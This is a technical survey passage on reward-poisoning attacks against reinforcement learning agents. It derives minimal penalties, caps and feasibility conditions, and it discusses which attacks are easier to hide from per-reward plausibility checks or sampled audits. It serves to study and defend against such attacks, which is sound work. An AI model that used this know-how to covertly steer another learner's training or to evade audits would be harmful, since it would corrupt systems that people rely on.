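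However, Yang and colleagues made the target by choosing those seven labels at random and adding up the shifts from flipping them, so a solution was certain to exist. The experiment tests whether the methods can recover a hidden set of flips, not whether an attacker could reach a harmful policy of its own choosing by flipping 14% of the labels, or at all. The fixed shifts also depend on the log-linear form. Yang and colleagues note that with a neural network, the effect of a flip generally changes with the current parameters, so the attacker would no longer have a fixed list of vectors to choose from.

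## The smallest penalty during online learning

An attacker who edits stored rewards makes each change once, but against an online learner the attacker has to repeat the change every time the learner receives that reward. The best edit of stored rewards therefore requires a large total change when it is used online. In the two-state environment, the edit that minimizes the largest change to any reward adds 0.6 for every step the learner stays in A, or about 6,000 over 10,000 steps. Nearly all of that is added while the learner is already doing what the attacker wants.

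Choosing a different norm doesn't solve the problem. The edit with the smallest total change adds 0.133 to the reward for staying in A, so the attacker's changes still add up to about 1,300 over 10,000 steps after the learner has adopted the target policy.

Rakhsha and colleagues avoid this by leaving the rewards for target actions unchanged. The attacker deducts only from the rewards for other actions, so it changes a reward only when the learner takes one of them. A learner that improves with experience does this less often over time. This non-target-only attack is the white-box baseline for U2, and Rakhsha and colleagues call it the state of the art. Its deductions, written Δ*, are the benchmark penalty.

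### Deriving the penalty

Write V†(s) and Q†(s, a) for the target policy's values and Q-values under the original rewards.

If the attacker leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged, it can calculate each penalty separately. V† depends only on those rewards, so poisoning the other rewards doesn't change it. For a non-target action a, Q†(s, a) includes that action's reward exactly once, at the first step, and only target rewards after that. Subtracting Δ(s, a) from the non-target reward therefore lowers Q†(s, a) by Δ(s, a) and leaves every other Q-value of the target policy unchanged. Raising the reward for a target action would change the value of every choice that leads to it, so the attacker would have to solve all the constraints together.

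The margin ε is a difference between scores, so the next step is to convert a difference in Q-values into one. Take the neighbour policy that chooses a in s and agrees with the target policy everywhere else. On average, the reward at any step equals the Q† of the chosen action minus γ times the V† of the next state. When these terms are added up along a run with the usual discounting, the V† terms cancel in pairs, much as the bonuses do in potential-based shaping. What remains is the target policy's return plus a discounted Q†(s, a) − V†(s) for each visit to s. Multiplying by (1 − γ) turns returns into scores and discounted visits into visit weights:

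target policy's score − neighbour's score = μ(s) · (V†(s) − Q†(s, a)),

where μ(s) is the visit weight of s under the neighbour policy. Rakhsha and colleagues use the same identity in their extended version. For the neighbour that stays in both states of the example, it gives 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.5, which matches the original scores of 0 for the target policy and 0.5 for the neighbour.

After the deduction, the target policy leads this neighbour by μ(s) · (V†(s) − Q†(s, a) + Δ(s, a)). Poisoned rewards don't change μ(s), so requiring a lead of at least ε and dividing by μ(s) gives

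Δ(s, a) ≥ Q†(s, a) − V†(s) + ε/μ(s).

If the right-hand side is negative, the target action already leads by enough, and no deduction is necessary. The smallest penalty for a non-target action is therefore

Δ*(s, a) = max(0, Q†(s, a) − V†(s) + ε/μ(s)),

and for a target action it is zero. Because a policy that beats all its neighbours by ε beats every other policy by ε, these penalties are enough. They are the same numbers as χ_ε, the deductions that gave the upper bound for stored rewards, but written in terms of values instead of scores.

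The attacker observes which action the learner takes and subtracts Δ* from the reward the environment then produces. If rewards are noisy, the attack does not change the noise.

### The two-state environment

None of the target actions pays anything, so V† is 0 in both states. Switching in A pays nothing and leads to B, which is also worth 0 under the target policy, so Q†(A, switch) = 0. Staying in B pays 1 once, so Q†(B, stay) = 1. Both neighbour policies put weight 0.5 on the state where they depart. With ε = 0.1, the margin term is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the penalties are

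Δ*(A, switch) = 0 − 0 + 0.2 = 0.2,

Δ*(B, stay) = 1 − 0 + 0.2 = 1.2.

Both non-target actions then have a reward of −0.2, and the scores are as follows:

| In A | In B | Calculation | Poisoned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | switch (target policy) | 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 | 0 |
| stay | stay | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.2) | −0.1 |
| switch | switch | 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0 | −0.1 |
| switch | stay (original best policy) | 0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.75 × (−0.2) | −0.2 |

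The target policy leads both neighbours by exactly 0.1 and the original best policy by 0.2.

These penalties are enough even though the original Q* values favour switching in A by 0.5 and staying in B by 1.5. Those values include the rewards of 1 that the learner would collect by staying in B indefinitely. The penalty on staying in B removes those rewards, and with them any reason to leave A, so the penalty in A only has to supply the margin. An attacker who reversed the Q* gaps one by one would offset the same future rewards more than once.

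The margin term divides by a visit weight, so it is large for states with little weight. Suppose only 1% of runs started in B. The neighbour that stays in both states would then give B a weight of 0.01, and the penalty for staying there would be 1 + 0.1/0.01 = 11. Of this, 1 offsets the real advantage of staying in B, and the other 10 is needed because what happens in B hardly affects the score, so it takes a very large deduction to lower the score by 0.1. Rakhsha and colleagues also express μ(s) through the discounted time that the target policy takes to reach s. The weight is small, and the margin term large, when that policy takes a long time to reach s from the starting states and from wherever the non-target action leads.

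The formula above uses the normalised score. In the U2 paper, Rakhsha and colleagues define the score without the factor (1 − γ) but keep that factor in the visit weights. With those definitions, the margin term should be (1 − γ)ε/μ(s), but the paper has ε/μ(s). For a margin of 0.1 on the unnormalised scale, the correct penalties in the example are 0.1 and 1.1, while the paper's formula gives 0.2 and 1.2. The attack still works, since larger deductions only increase the target policy's lead, but the penalties are no longer the smallest possible. With a discount factor of 0.99, the margin term is 100 times too large.

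### Smallest in every norm

The best edit of stored rewards depends on the norm used to measure its size, because an attacker who can raise target rewards can make a larger change in one place and a smaller one in another.

A non-target-only attacker can't make one change smaller by making another larger. Each non-target action has its own threshold, which doesn't depend on the deductions made elsewhere, and any successful attack must change that action's reward by at least Δ*(s, a). No p-norm falls when a single change gets bigger, so the attack that makes each change as small as possible has the smallest norm for every p. For p = ∞, it isn't the only attack with the smallest norm. The attacker in the example could deduct 1.2 instead of 0.2 from the reward for switching in A without affecting the largest change, though it would then deduct more each time the learner switched there.

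In the conference version, Rakhsha and colleagues prove that these deductions satisfy the constraints, but not that smaller ones would fail. The threshold shows that they would. In the U2 paper, Rakhsha and colleagues claim that a non-target-only attack succeeds if and only if every deduction is at least Δ*. The "only if" part is slightly too strong. If switching in A originally gave a reward of −1, its threshold would be −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, and the attacker could add up to 0.8 to that reward without losing the margin. The addition would be pointless but would still count as a change, so Δ* = 0 remains the smallest choice there.

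"Smallest" applies only among attacks that leave target rewards alone. The three attacks on the example compare as follows over 10,000 steps, if the learner starts in B, stays there 300 times, and then follows the target policy for the rest of the run:

| Attack | Largest change to a reward | Steps with a changed reward | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest largest change for stored rewards | 0.6 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
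| Smallest total change for stored rewards | 1.133 | 9,999 | about 1,630 |
| Benchmark penalty Δ* | 1.2 | 300 | 360 |

Which of these attacks is easiest to hide depends on what the defender looks for. *Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control* (Ma, 2021) points out that an attacker can be detected either by changing a single data point too much, which an outlier detector may catch, or by intervening too often. Compared with the first attack in the table, Δ* doubles the largest change and cuts the number of interventions by 97%. This makes it easier to catch by checking each reward for plausibility, but much harder to catch by auditing a random sample of steps.

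### The bound on the cost

Suppose the learner takes a non-target action on N of its T steps. On all the other steps the attacker changes nothing and the learner does what the attacker wants, so the cost is zero. On each of the N steps, the attacker pays the deduction, which is at most the largest penalty Δ_max, plus λ if it also counts a cost for each off-target step. The total is therefore at most (Δ_max + λ) · N, and dividing by T gives

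average cost per step ≤ (Δ_max + λ) · N/T.

With 300 deviations in the example, the changes to rewards add up to at most 1.2 × 300 = 360. The total reaches 360 only if every deviation is a stay in B. If half are switches in A instead, the total is 150 × 1.2 + 150 × 0.2 = 210. With λ = 1 and 10,000 steps, the average cost is at most 2.2 × 300/10,000 = 0.066.

Rakhsha and colleagues state the bound for a sequence of L learners that each train for T steps. They replace N with the number of mistakes that the learners' performance guarantee allows. To limit the chance that any guarantee fails to at most δ, they require each learner's guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ/L.

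The replacement relies on the target policy being the only one within ε of the best, so that every step off target is a mistake by the learner's own standard. Δ* doesn't meet this condition, because it leaves the neighbouring policies exactly ε behind, and both papers that count mistakes in this way treat such a policy as good enough. In the example, a learner could settle on staying in both states, 0.1 behind the target policy, without making a mistake at tolerance 0.1. The attacker can fix this by adding 0.01 to each penalty, which puts the neighbours 0.105 behind, so that every deviation counts as a mistake.

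The attacker also minimises only this upper bound, not the actual total deduction. Larger penalties could teach some learners faster. For example, if deducting 1.5 from staying in B reduced the deviations from 300 to 150, the total deduction would be at most 225 instead of 360. The bound doesn't reflect this, because the number of mistakes in it is fixed once the attacker has chosen ε.

An attack that changes only non-target rewards doesn't always make the smallest total change. Changes to target rewards add up when the learner keeps earning those rewards, but in a single long run of the two-state environment, the target policy leaves B once and never returns. An attacker could add 0.6 to the reward for switching in B, deduct 0.9 from staying there, and deduct 0.5 from switching in A. This gives the same margin of 0.1, and the total change in the run with 300 stays in B is 270.6 instead of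 360. If training consisted of many short episodes, half of them starting in B, the attacker would have to add the 0.6 repeatedly, and the advantage would disappear.

### From regret to deviations

For average reward, the learner's guarantee is usually a bound on regret, so the attacker needs to know how many deviations a given regret allows. The values also need a new definition, because undiscounted rewards can add up without limit. V†(s) is now the total amount by which the target policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its long-run average when it starts in s.

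Under the poisoned rewards, the identity between scores and values makes every non-target action worse than the target action by at least ε/μ_max, where μ_max is the largest weight that any neighbour policy gives to the state where it departs. Each deviation therefore adds at least ε/μ_max to the learner's expected regret. The one complication is that a run may start in a good state and end in a bad one, which can hide some of the loss, but never more than twice the largest |V†|. In expectation, this gives the bound of Rakhsha and colleagues:

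N ≤ (μ_max/ε) · (regret + 2 · largest |V†|).

The total change to the rewards is at most the number of deviations times Δ_max. If regret grows with the square root of T, the number of deviations and the total change grow no faster.

The two-state environment doesn't qualify because the target policy never returns to B, so B's long-run weight is zero. Suppose instead that the next state is random on 10% of steps, whatever action the learner takes. Each action then has its intended effect 95% of the time, and every policy keeps visiting both states. Each state has a long-run weight of 0.5 under each neighbour policy. The rewards for target actions are still zero, so V† is zero, and the penalties for a margin of 0.1 are again 0.2 and 1.2.

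The bound is exact in this version. Under the poisoned rewards, the target policy earns 0 per step and every non-target action earns −0.2, so regret is 0.2 times the number of deviations. A learner with a regret of 60 has deviated 300 times, and the formula gives the same number, (0.5/0.1) × 60 = 300.

How useful the result is depends on the regret guarantee. For UCRL, an algorithm that plans as if the environment were the most favourable one consistent with its data, Rakhsha and colleagues cite the bound

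regret ≤ 34 · D · |S| · √(|A| · T · log(T/δ)),

which holds with probability 1 − δ. D is the environment's diameter, the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to get between, and here it is about 1.05. With T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 35,000. But a learner that was off target on every step would have a regret of only 2,000, so the guarantee doesn't exclude even that. It begins to do so after about 4.7 million steps. The theorem shows that the attack's average cost eventually falls towards zero, but it gives little idea of the cost in a run of ordinary length. Real learners may do far better than their guarantees, and that has to be measured.

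### With a single state

Research on reward poisoning of online learners started with a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit. The learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and each arm gives a random reward with a fixed mean. A bandit is a reinforcement learning environment with only one state.

With one state, every policy gives that state a weight of 1, so the margin term is simply ε. Write r(a) for the mean reward of arm a and r† for that of the target arm. Pulling a once and the target arm ever after differs from always pulling the target arm only in the first reward, so Q†(a) − V† = r(a) − r†. The benchmark penalty becomes

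Δ*(a) = max(0, r(a) − r† + ε).

This is the oracle attack that Jun, Li, Ma and Zhu described in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018). It is called an "oracle" attack because the attacker knows the arms' true mean rewards, which are all there is to know about a bandit environment. Suppose the target arm has a mean reward of 0.3, two other arms have means of 0.8 and 0.1, and the margin is 0.1. The attacker deducts 0.6 whenever the learner pulls the better arm. It deducts nothing from the worse arm, which already trails the target by 0.2.

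The earlier argument about the attacker's total deductions also applies here. After the deductions, every other arm trails the target by at least ε, so each pull of one adds at least ε to the learner's regret. The regret of good bandit algorithms grows only with the logarithm of T, so the attacker's total deductions grow no faster than that.

Under the bandit formula, an arm with the same mean reward as the target arm only needs a penalty equal to the margin. With several states, an action can give the same reward as the target action and still need a large penalty because it leads to a better state. Q† accounts for this, so the attacker has to know the transitions as well as the rewards.

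### What the simulations measured

Rakhsha and colleagues simulated two environments of this kind. The original rewards depend only on the state, so actions differ only in which state they lead to. The smaller environment is a chain of four states with two actions, left and right. The reward is 0.5 in two states and −0.5 in a third, and the experimenters varied it in the fourth. An action succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise the next state is random. The target policy is to go right in every state. The larger environment is a navigation task with nine states, two actions in each, and the same 10% chance of a random move. The reward is −2.5 in three states, 1 in two, and 0 in three, and the experimenters again varied it in the last.

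The online experiments set the varying reward to −2.5 and the margin to 0.1. The victim used UCRL to maximize average reward. The experiments compared Δ* with no attack and with attacks that solve the stored-rewards problem for p = 1 and p = ∞. Results were averaged over 20 runs. Under Δ*, the learner adopted the target policy, and both the share of steps off target and the average cost kept falling. Under the attacks designed for stored rewards, the total cost grew in proportion to time, as the theory predicts. The result was the same in both environments.

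Against a planner, the largest change needed was sometimes much smaller with the unrestricted edit, as it is in the two-state environment. But computing Δ* was faster, taking about 0.0003 seconds with four states and 0.62 seconds with 100.

Leaving target actions alone saves far more computation when the attacker can also change the transitions. In the extended version, Rakhsha and colleagues study attackers who poison both rewards and transitions. If the attacker changes neither for target actions, the problem is convex and splits into a separate small problem for each non-target action. The general problem isn't convex, and their approximate method solves the restricted problem repeatedly from different starting points. For a chain of 100 states, the restricted attack took 1.27 seconds and the general attack took 273 seconds.

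The extended version also includes a discounted setting, with γ = 0.99 and a Q-learner that chooses its action at random on 0.1% of steps. The attack again succeeded with little change to the rewards, but the averages levelled off instead of continuing to fall, because this learner never stops exploring. In the two-state environment, the remaining penalties would be negligible. Half of the random choices would be off target, so a learner that had settled in A would switch out of it on about 0.05% of steps, with a penalty of 0.2 each time. The penalties would total about 1 over 10,000 steps, compared with 6,000 for the stored-rewards edit.

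These experiments support the main prediction, that an attack that leaves the target actions unchanged needs less poisoning per step as the learner improves, while one that changes their rewards doesn't. But the experiments cover fewer cases than the theorems. Rakhsha and colleagues tested online attacks on rewards alone only against UCRL with average reward, and their attacks on the Q-learner poisoned both rewards and transitions. For discounted learners, then, only the proof supports using Δ* to attack rewards alone. The attacker never used the learner's algorithm, but each setting had only one algorithm, so the experiments can't show how much the amount of poisoning needed varies between learners. Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their results which algorithms are most vulnerable.

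## When an attack fails despite full knowledge

The benchmark penalty exists for every environment and every target policy only because the attacker may deduct any amount. If deductions are limited, an attacker can know exactly which change it needs and still be unable to make it. For example, an attacker who works through star ratings can't send a negative number, and one who has to get past a filter may be unable to deduct the 1.2 that staying in B requires.

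An attacker who can set rewards to any value can also fail if the learner generalises across actions, estimating rewards from features that several actions share instead of separately for each action. Changing one reward then shifts its estimates for several actions, and the attacker may find no set of changes that ranks the target action above all the others.

### A cap on each change

Zhang and colleagues study an attacker that can see a Q-learner's table and change each reward by at most Δ. They call an attack feasible if the expected number of rounds in which the learner is off the attacker's target is finite, even in an endless run.

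An attacker who reacts to the learner sends rewards that follow no fixed distribution. The usual proof that Q-learning converges therefore doesn't apply, and the poisoned table may never settle. Zhang and colleagues prove instead that every entry eventually stays near its true value:

Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ).

The proof compares the victim with two imaginary learners that start from the same table and go through the same states and actions. The first always receives the honest reward plus Δ, and the second the honest reward minus Δ. At each step, all three learners replace the same entry with a weighted average of its old value and a new estimate, which is the reward plus γ times the highest value in the next state. Raising the old value, the reward or the next state's values never lowers the result. So if the first learner's table is at least as high as the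 victim's everywhere before a step, it still is afterwards. Since the tables start out equal, the victim's table can never rise above the first learner's. By the same argument, it can never fall below the second learner's.

The imaginary learners are easy to analyse because a constant bonus leaves them in an ordinary environment. Both learn from the victim's actions rather than ones they would choose themselves, but Q-learning still converges under the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes. A bonus of Δ at every step adds Δ/(1 − γ) to the discounted return, so the two tables converge to Q* plus and minus that amount.

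Zhang and colleagues claim that the victim's table falls inside these limits after a finite time. This is slightly too strong, because the upper learner may approach its limit from above, so the proof shows only that the table eventually comes within any given distance of the limits. Their conclusions about attacks still hold because they apply only to caps strictly below a threshold.

Huang and Zhu's robust region depends on the same sum, but it applies only to attackers whose false costs form a fixed table. The new bound covers every attacker with the same cap, including one who sees each update the learner makes.

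Two Q-values can move towards each other by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ) in total, which gives two thresholds:

Δ₁ = ½(1 − γ) · (the smallest lead, over all states, of the best action over the next best),

Δ₂ = ½(1 − γ) · (the largest lead, over all states, of the best action over the target action).

If the cap is below Δ₁, the learner still learns the original best policy. If it is below Δ₂, the learner rejects the target action in at least one state, though it may not learn the original best policy either.

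In the two-state environment, Δ₁ is 0.125 and Δ₂ is 0.375, the same limit as for fixed false costs. Suppose the cap is 0.3. The attacker can add 0.3 to the reward for staying in A and subtract 0.3 from the rewards for switching in A and staying in B. Staying in A is then worth 0.6 and switching is worth 0.4, so the attack changes the learner's policy in A to staying. But staying in B is still worth 1.4, against 0.3 for leaving, so the attacker can't make the learner leave B.

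### A fixed attack that works

Zhang and colleagues also identify a cap above which an attack is certain to work:

Δ₃ = ½(1 + γ) · (the largest lead of a non-target action over the target action).

The attack adapts the construction behind Ma and colleagues' upper bound for poisoned datasets. The attacker raises the true Q* values of target actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowers those of non-target actions by the same amount. If Δ is above Δ₃, this is enough to put the target action ahead in every state. The rewards that produce the new table, Q′, are

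R′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · max Q′(s′, a′).

The first term changes by Δ/(1 + γ), and the second by at most γ times as much. The reward therefore changes by at most Δ, which is within the cap. The attack is non-adaptive, because the change depends only on the state and the action. The learner faces a fixed reward function, and its table converges to Q′.

The expected number of rounds off target is finite, and the proof bounds it by a multiple of the fifth power of the time the learner needs to try every action in every state. Attacks that react to the learner can be much faster.

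In the two-state environment, Δ₃ is 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125. With a cap of 1.2, the attacker moves each Q-value by 1.2/1.5 = 0.8:

| Choice | Q* | New Q-value | Reward that produces it | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A (target) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.65 | +0.65 |
| Switch in A | 1 | 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Stay in B | 2 | 1.2 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| Switch in B (target) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.65 | +0.65 |

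The attack works and uses barely half of what the cap allows. The general formula has to cover the worst case, in which an action's own value and the best value in the next state move in opposite directions by the full amount, but here they don't.

A simpler attack needs even less. It adds t to the rewards for both target actions and subtracts t from the reward for staying in B. The target policy is then worth 2t from B, and staying in B forever is worth 2(1 − t), so any t above 0.5 is enough.

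No attack with a cap below 0.5 can succeed here, even if it reacts to the learner. Suppose the learner permanently adopts the target policy under a cap of t. In the long run, its value for switching in B can't exceed 2t, which is the value of receiving the maximum bonus at every step under the target policy. Let v be the lowest level to which that value keeps returning. Staying in B for one more step gives a reward of at least 1 − t and leaves the learner in B, so the value of staying can't remain below 1 − t + v/2. For the learner to keep preferring to switch, v must be at least that large, so v is at least 2 − 2t. Since v is also at most 2t, t must be at least 0.5.

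The exact threshold in this environment is therefore 0.5, while the general formulas only place it between 0.375 and 1.125. Δ₂ is too low because it is calculated as if the attacker could push the value of staying in B all the way down and the value of switching all the way up at the same time. An attacker can't do both, because both values depend on what the learner expects to earn later.

Δ₃ is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times as large as Δ₂. The ratio is 3 with a discount factor of 0.5, 19 with 0.9, and 199 with 0.99. At the discount factors practitioners commonly use, the thresholds therefore leave a wide range of caps undecided.

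Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of five states. Each move left or right costs 0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end pays 1 and ends the episode. The target policy goes right everywhere except in the left-most state, where it walks into the wall. With a discount factor of 0.9, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 0.0069 and Δ₃ is 0.132. The first two coincide because the target policy has to overturn only one lead, which is also the smallest in the chain. With a cap of 0.2, the fixed attack left the learner off target for an average of 9,430 of the first 100,000 rounds. (The learner's step size stayed at 0.9 instead of shrinking, but this is harmless where moves and rewards involve no chance.)

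With a cap of 0.1, all the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried on this chain also kept the number of rounds off target low. They concluded that Δ₃ is not tight. The two-state environment shows that this is right, but these runs are weak evidence for it, because feasibility concerns an endless run and these runs were finite. If the attacker adds 0.1 to the reward for walking into the wall and subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every move to the right, staying at the wall is worth 0 and walking to the goal is still worth about 0.04. If episodes end only at the goal, a learner with enough time should come to prefer the goal. A fixed attack needs a cap of about 0.103 to prevent this.

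Based on their thresholds, Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action has a much higher value than the others. This defence helps only if the attacker's cap stays the same. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the gaps between action values ten times as large, but a filter that rejects changes above a certain percentage of the usual reward would also allow changes ten times as large.

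### Rewards confined to a range

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* requires the poisoned reward itself to lie between 0 and 1, like the original reward. The attacker can therefore lower a high reward by a large amount but cannot lower a reward that is already 0.

This is enough to stop every non-target-only attack in the two-state environment. The target policy scores 0 there, so the attacker has to make every other policy score below 0. The attacker can cut the reward for staying in B from 1 to 0, but no further. All four policies then score 0, so the rewards don't favor the target policy.

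Rangi and colleagues give an example in which the attacker can't even make the target policy tie for best. It also has two states, and the learner chooses whether to stay or switch at each of two steps per episode. The reward for staying is 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, while the reward for switching is 1 in either. The attacker wants the learner always to stay. Starting in the first state, the target policy earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Switching and then staying earns at least 0.6, even if the attacker reduces the reward for switching to zero. The attacker can't reduce the 0.6 because staying in the second state is itself a target action, and the attack must leave the rewards for target actions unchanged.

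The example proves that for some environments and target policies, every attack of this kind fails, even when the attacker knows everything about the environment. It doesn't prove that bounded rewards are generally safe, though the paper's summary table is easy to misread that way because it lists reward manipulation with bounded rewards simply as "Infeasible". If staying in the first state gave a reward of 0.5, for instance, the target policy would have a return of 1 from there, and the attacker would only have to cut the switching rewards to 0.

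The proof also depends on the rule that the attacker can't change target rewards. If it could raise the reward for staying in the first state from 0.25 to 0.35, the target policy would earn 0.7 and beat the alternative, with every reward still between 0 and 1. The attacker would then have to change rewards by a total of 0.2 in every episode that starts in the first state, or 2,000 over 10,000 such episodes. Rangi and colleagues impose the rule to avoid changes that continue indefinitely, so their result rules out only attacks that make a small total change to rewards. The same is true of the two-state environment, where the edit of stored rewards that minimises the largest change uses only rewards between 0 and 0.6.

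An attacker who can also replace the learner's actions can get around the limit, as Rangi and colleagues show.

### When actions share features

Both limits so far concern what the attacker can send. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study a limit that comes from how the environment's rewards relate to one another. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has a vector of d features, φ(s, a). The reward at step h of an episode is a weighted sum of these features, φ(s, a) · θ_h, with the same weights θ_h for every pair. The transition probabilities are a sum of d fixed distributions weighted by the features, so Q-values are also linear in the features. A tabular MDP is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

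A bandit with three arms shows how shared features can protect a learner. The first arm has features (1, 0), the second has (0, 1), and the target arm has (0.4, 0.4). The true weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so the arms' rewards are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4. The attacker doesn't change the target arm's reward, so any weights that fit it must add up to 1. At least one of the other arms then has an estimated reward of 0.5 or more, which is above the target arm's 0.4, so a learner that uses the linear model can't rank the target arm first.

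Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general test. They call an environment attackable for a given target policy if, against any no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow that policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The test looks for poisoned weights θ† that give the target policy the largest possible margin:

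maximise ε over all weights θ†₁, …, θ†_H,

subject to

Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every non-target action a,

φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ_h,

‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d.

All three conditions apply at every step h. The first two apply in every state that the target policy has a positive chance of visiting at that step. Q† is the value of taking an action and then following the target policy, with rewards given by θ†.

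The first condition puts the target action ahead by at least ε. The second leaves that action's reward unchanged, so the attacker changes no rewards while the learner takes it. The third limits the size of the poisoned weights. Without it, and with a separate feature for every pair, the attacker could make the margin arbitrarily large by increasing its deductions. Because Q† is linear in the weights, the program is convex and standard software can solve it. According to the theorem, the environment is attackable exactly when the largest margin, ε*, is positive. In the three-arm example, the attacker can at best make both rival arms appear to give a reward of 0.5, so ε* is −0.1.

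The solution also gives a white-box attack. The attacker computes θ† once. It leaves the reward unchanged when the learner takes a target action in a state on the target policy's path, and replaces the reward with φ(s, a) · θ† on all other steps.

### The two halves of the proof

The first half, that a positive margin ε* makes the environment attackable, follows from the argument used for the benchmark penalty. Each deviation adds at least ε* to the learner's regret, so a bound on the regret also limits the number of deviations.

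This step needs more care than it gets, because the program doesn't limit what the learner can earn from non-target actions in states the target policy never visits. Suppose every episode in the two-state environment starts in A and lasts ten steps, and the target policy never visits B. Poisoned rewards of −1.7 for switching in A, 1 for staying in B and 0 for the target actions satisfy every condition with a margin of 1.7, because Q† is calculated on the assumption that a learner who reaches B will switch straight back. A learner that stays in B instead earns −1.7 + 9 = 7.3, while the target policy earns 0. In the tabular setting, the attacker can also lower the reward for staying in B, without having to keep poisoning rewards indefinitely. With shared features, it may be unable to do this. For attackers who must estimate the environment, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues add an assumption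 that keeps the learner within a set of states where the margin holds.

The second half shows that when the margin is negative, at least one learner cannot be successfully attacked with only small total changes to its rewards. The argument uses LSVI-UCB, an algorithm that fits a linear model of Q-values to its past experience, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest sum. Suppose such an attack succeeded against it. The learner would follow the target policy in nearly every episode and collect many unaltered rewards for target actions. The attacker's total changes would be small by comparison, so the learner's estimates for those actions would approach their true values, and their bonuses would shrink towards zero.

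Yet whenever the learner follows the target policy in an episode, no other action can have a higher estimate plus bonus than the target action. The learner's weights would therefore describe rewards that match the honest ones on target actions and make no other action better. Those weights would solve the program with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts the assumption that the largest margin is negative.

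### Earlier results as special cases

When episodes last one step, the program gives the condition that Wang, Xu and Wang found for linear bandits in 2022. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also report a margin of −0.1 (0.5 minus 0.6) for Rangi and colleagues' example. Getting this number requires replacing the limit on the weights with a requirement that rewards stay between 0 and 1. The limit as written would allow negative rewards for switching, which would make the margin positive. Episodes must also be able to start in either state. If they all started in the first, the target policy would never visit the second, and the attacker could lower the 0.6 as well.

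The link to Zhang and colleagues is looser. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues replace the limit on the weights with a cap of Δ on each change and derive

ε* = 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ).

This is the margin that the fixed attack behind Δ₃ achieves, but a larger one is possible. In the two-state environment with a cap of 1.1, an attacker who deducts 1.1 from both non-target rewards satisfies every condition with a margin of 0.1, whereas the formula gives −0.03, which would wrongly imply that no attack works. The attack behind Δ₃ also changes target rewards, which the program forbids. In this environment, the program's threshold is a cap of 1, compared with 0.5 for an attacker who may change any reward.

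### How far the robustness result reaches

A negative margin means that one particular learner resists attacks that make only small total changes to the rewards, but other learners may not. In the three-arm example, a learner that ignores the features and keeps a separate average for each arm is easy to mislead. The attacker deducts 0.4 whenever the learner pulls the first arm, which lowers that arm's average to 0.3. The other two arms then both average 0.1 less than the target arm, and the total deducted grows only logarithmically with time if the bandit algorithm is good. The robustness therefore depends on the environment, features and learner together, although Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call it "intrinsic" to the environment.

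They also describe the resistant learner as vanilla LSVI-UCB, but their proof modifies the algorithm. The standard version uses constant regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights close to zero. In the proof, the penalty grows with the square root of the number of episodes and in proportion to the number of states, so it would be infinite in an environment with infinitely many states. The modified algorithm is still a no-regret learner, but its regret bound grows with T^(3/4) instead of the square root of T.

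The claim of robustness is weaker still when the margin is zero. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues count this case as robust, but their argument considers only attacks that leave target rewards unchanged. Under that restriction, the attacker can do no better than force a tie in the two-state environment with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the attacker cuts the reward for staying in B to 0 and also adds 0.01 to the reward for both target actions. The learner then loses 0.01 each time it deviates. Over 100 million steps, a learner whose regret is 10,000, the square root of the number of steps, deviates at most 1 million times. The bonuses and the deductions each total at most 1 million, so the attacker changes rewards by at most 0.02 per step on average. For longer runs it can choose a smaller bonus, and both the average change per step and the share of deviations shrink towards zero. The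 environment is therefore attackable by the paper's definition if the attacker knows how long training will last.

### Tests on control tasks

Real control problems are rarely linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, a method for learning features that make a task approximately linear. They applied it to three simulated tasks. In Half-Cheetah, where a two-legged robot has to run forwards, the attacker wanted it to run backwards. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb one hill, the attacker wanted it to climb the opposite one. In Pendulum, the attacker wanted the learner to hold the pendulum sideways instead of upright. They obtained each target policy by training an agent on altered rewards.

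CTRL is partly random, so repeated runs on the same task give different features, and the program may classify one version as vulnerable and another as robust. For each task, the experimenters collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust versions and ran the white-box attack for up to 20,000 episodes. They tested the predictions by checking whether the total change to the rewards flattened out and whether the learner ended up doing what the attacker wanted. To judge flattening, they fitted a straight line to the total's early growth and checked whether the later total stayed below it.

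| Task | Predicted vulnerable: cost flattened | Predicted vulnerable: attacker's goal reached | Predicted robust: cost did not flatten | Predicted robust: goal not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The agreement is high, and a small grid-world task gave similar figures. The successes show that the attack often works in practice when the program finds a positive margin, even though the tasks are only approximately linear. The failures are harder to interpret because the percentages come only from the attack that the program supplies. When the best margin is zero or negative, that attack doesn't make the target policy the best one even in theory, so its failure is only weak evidence that a different attack would also have failed.

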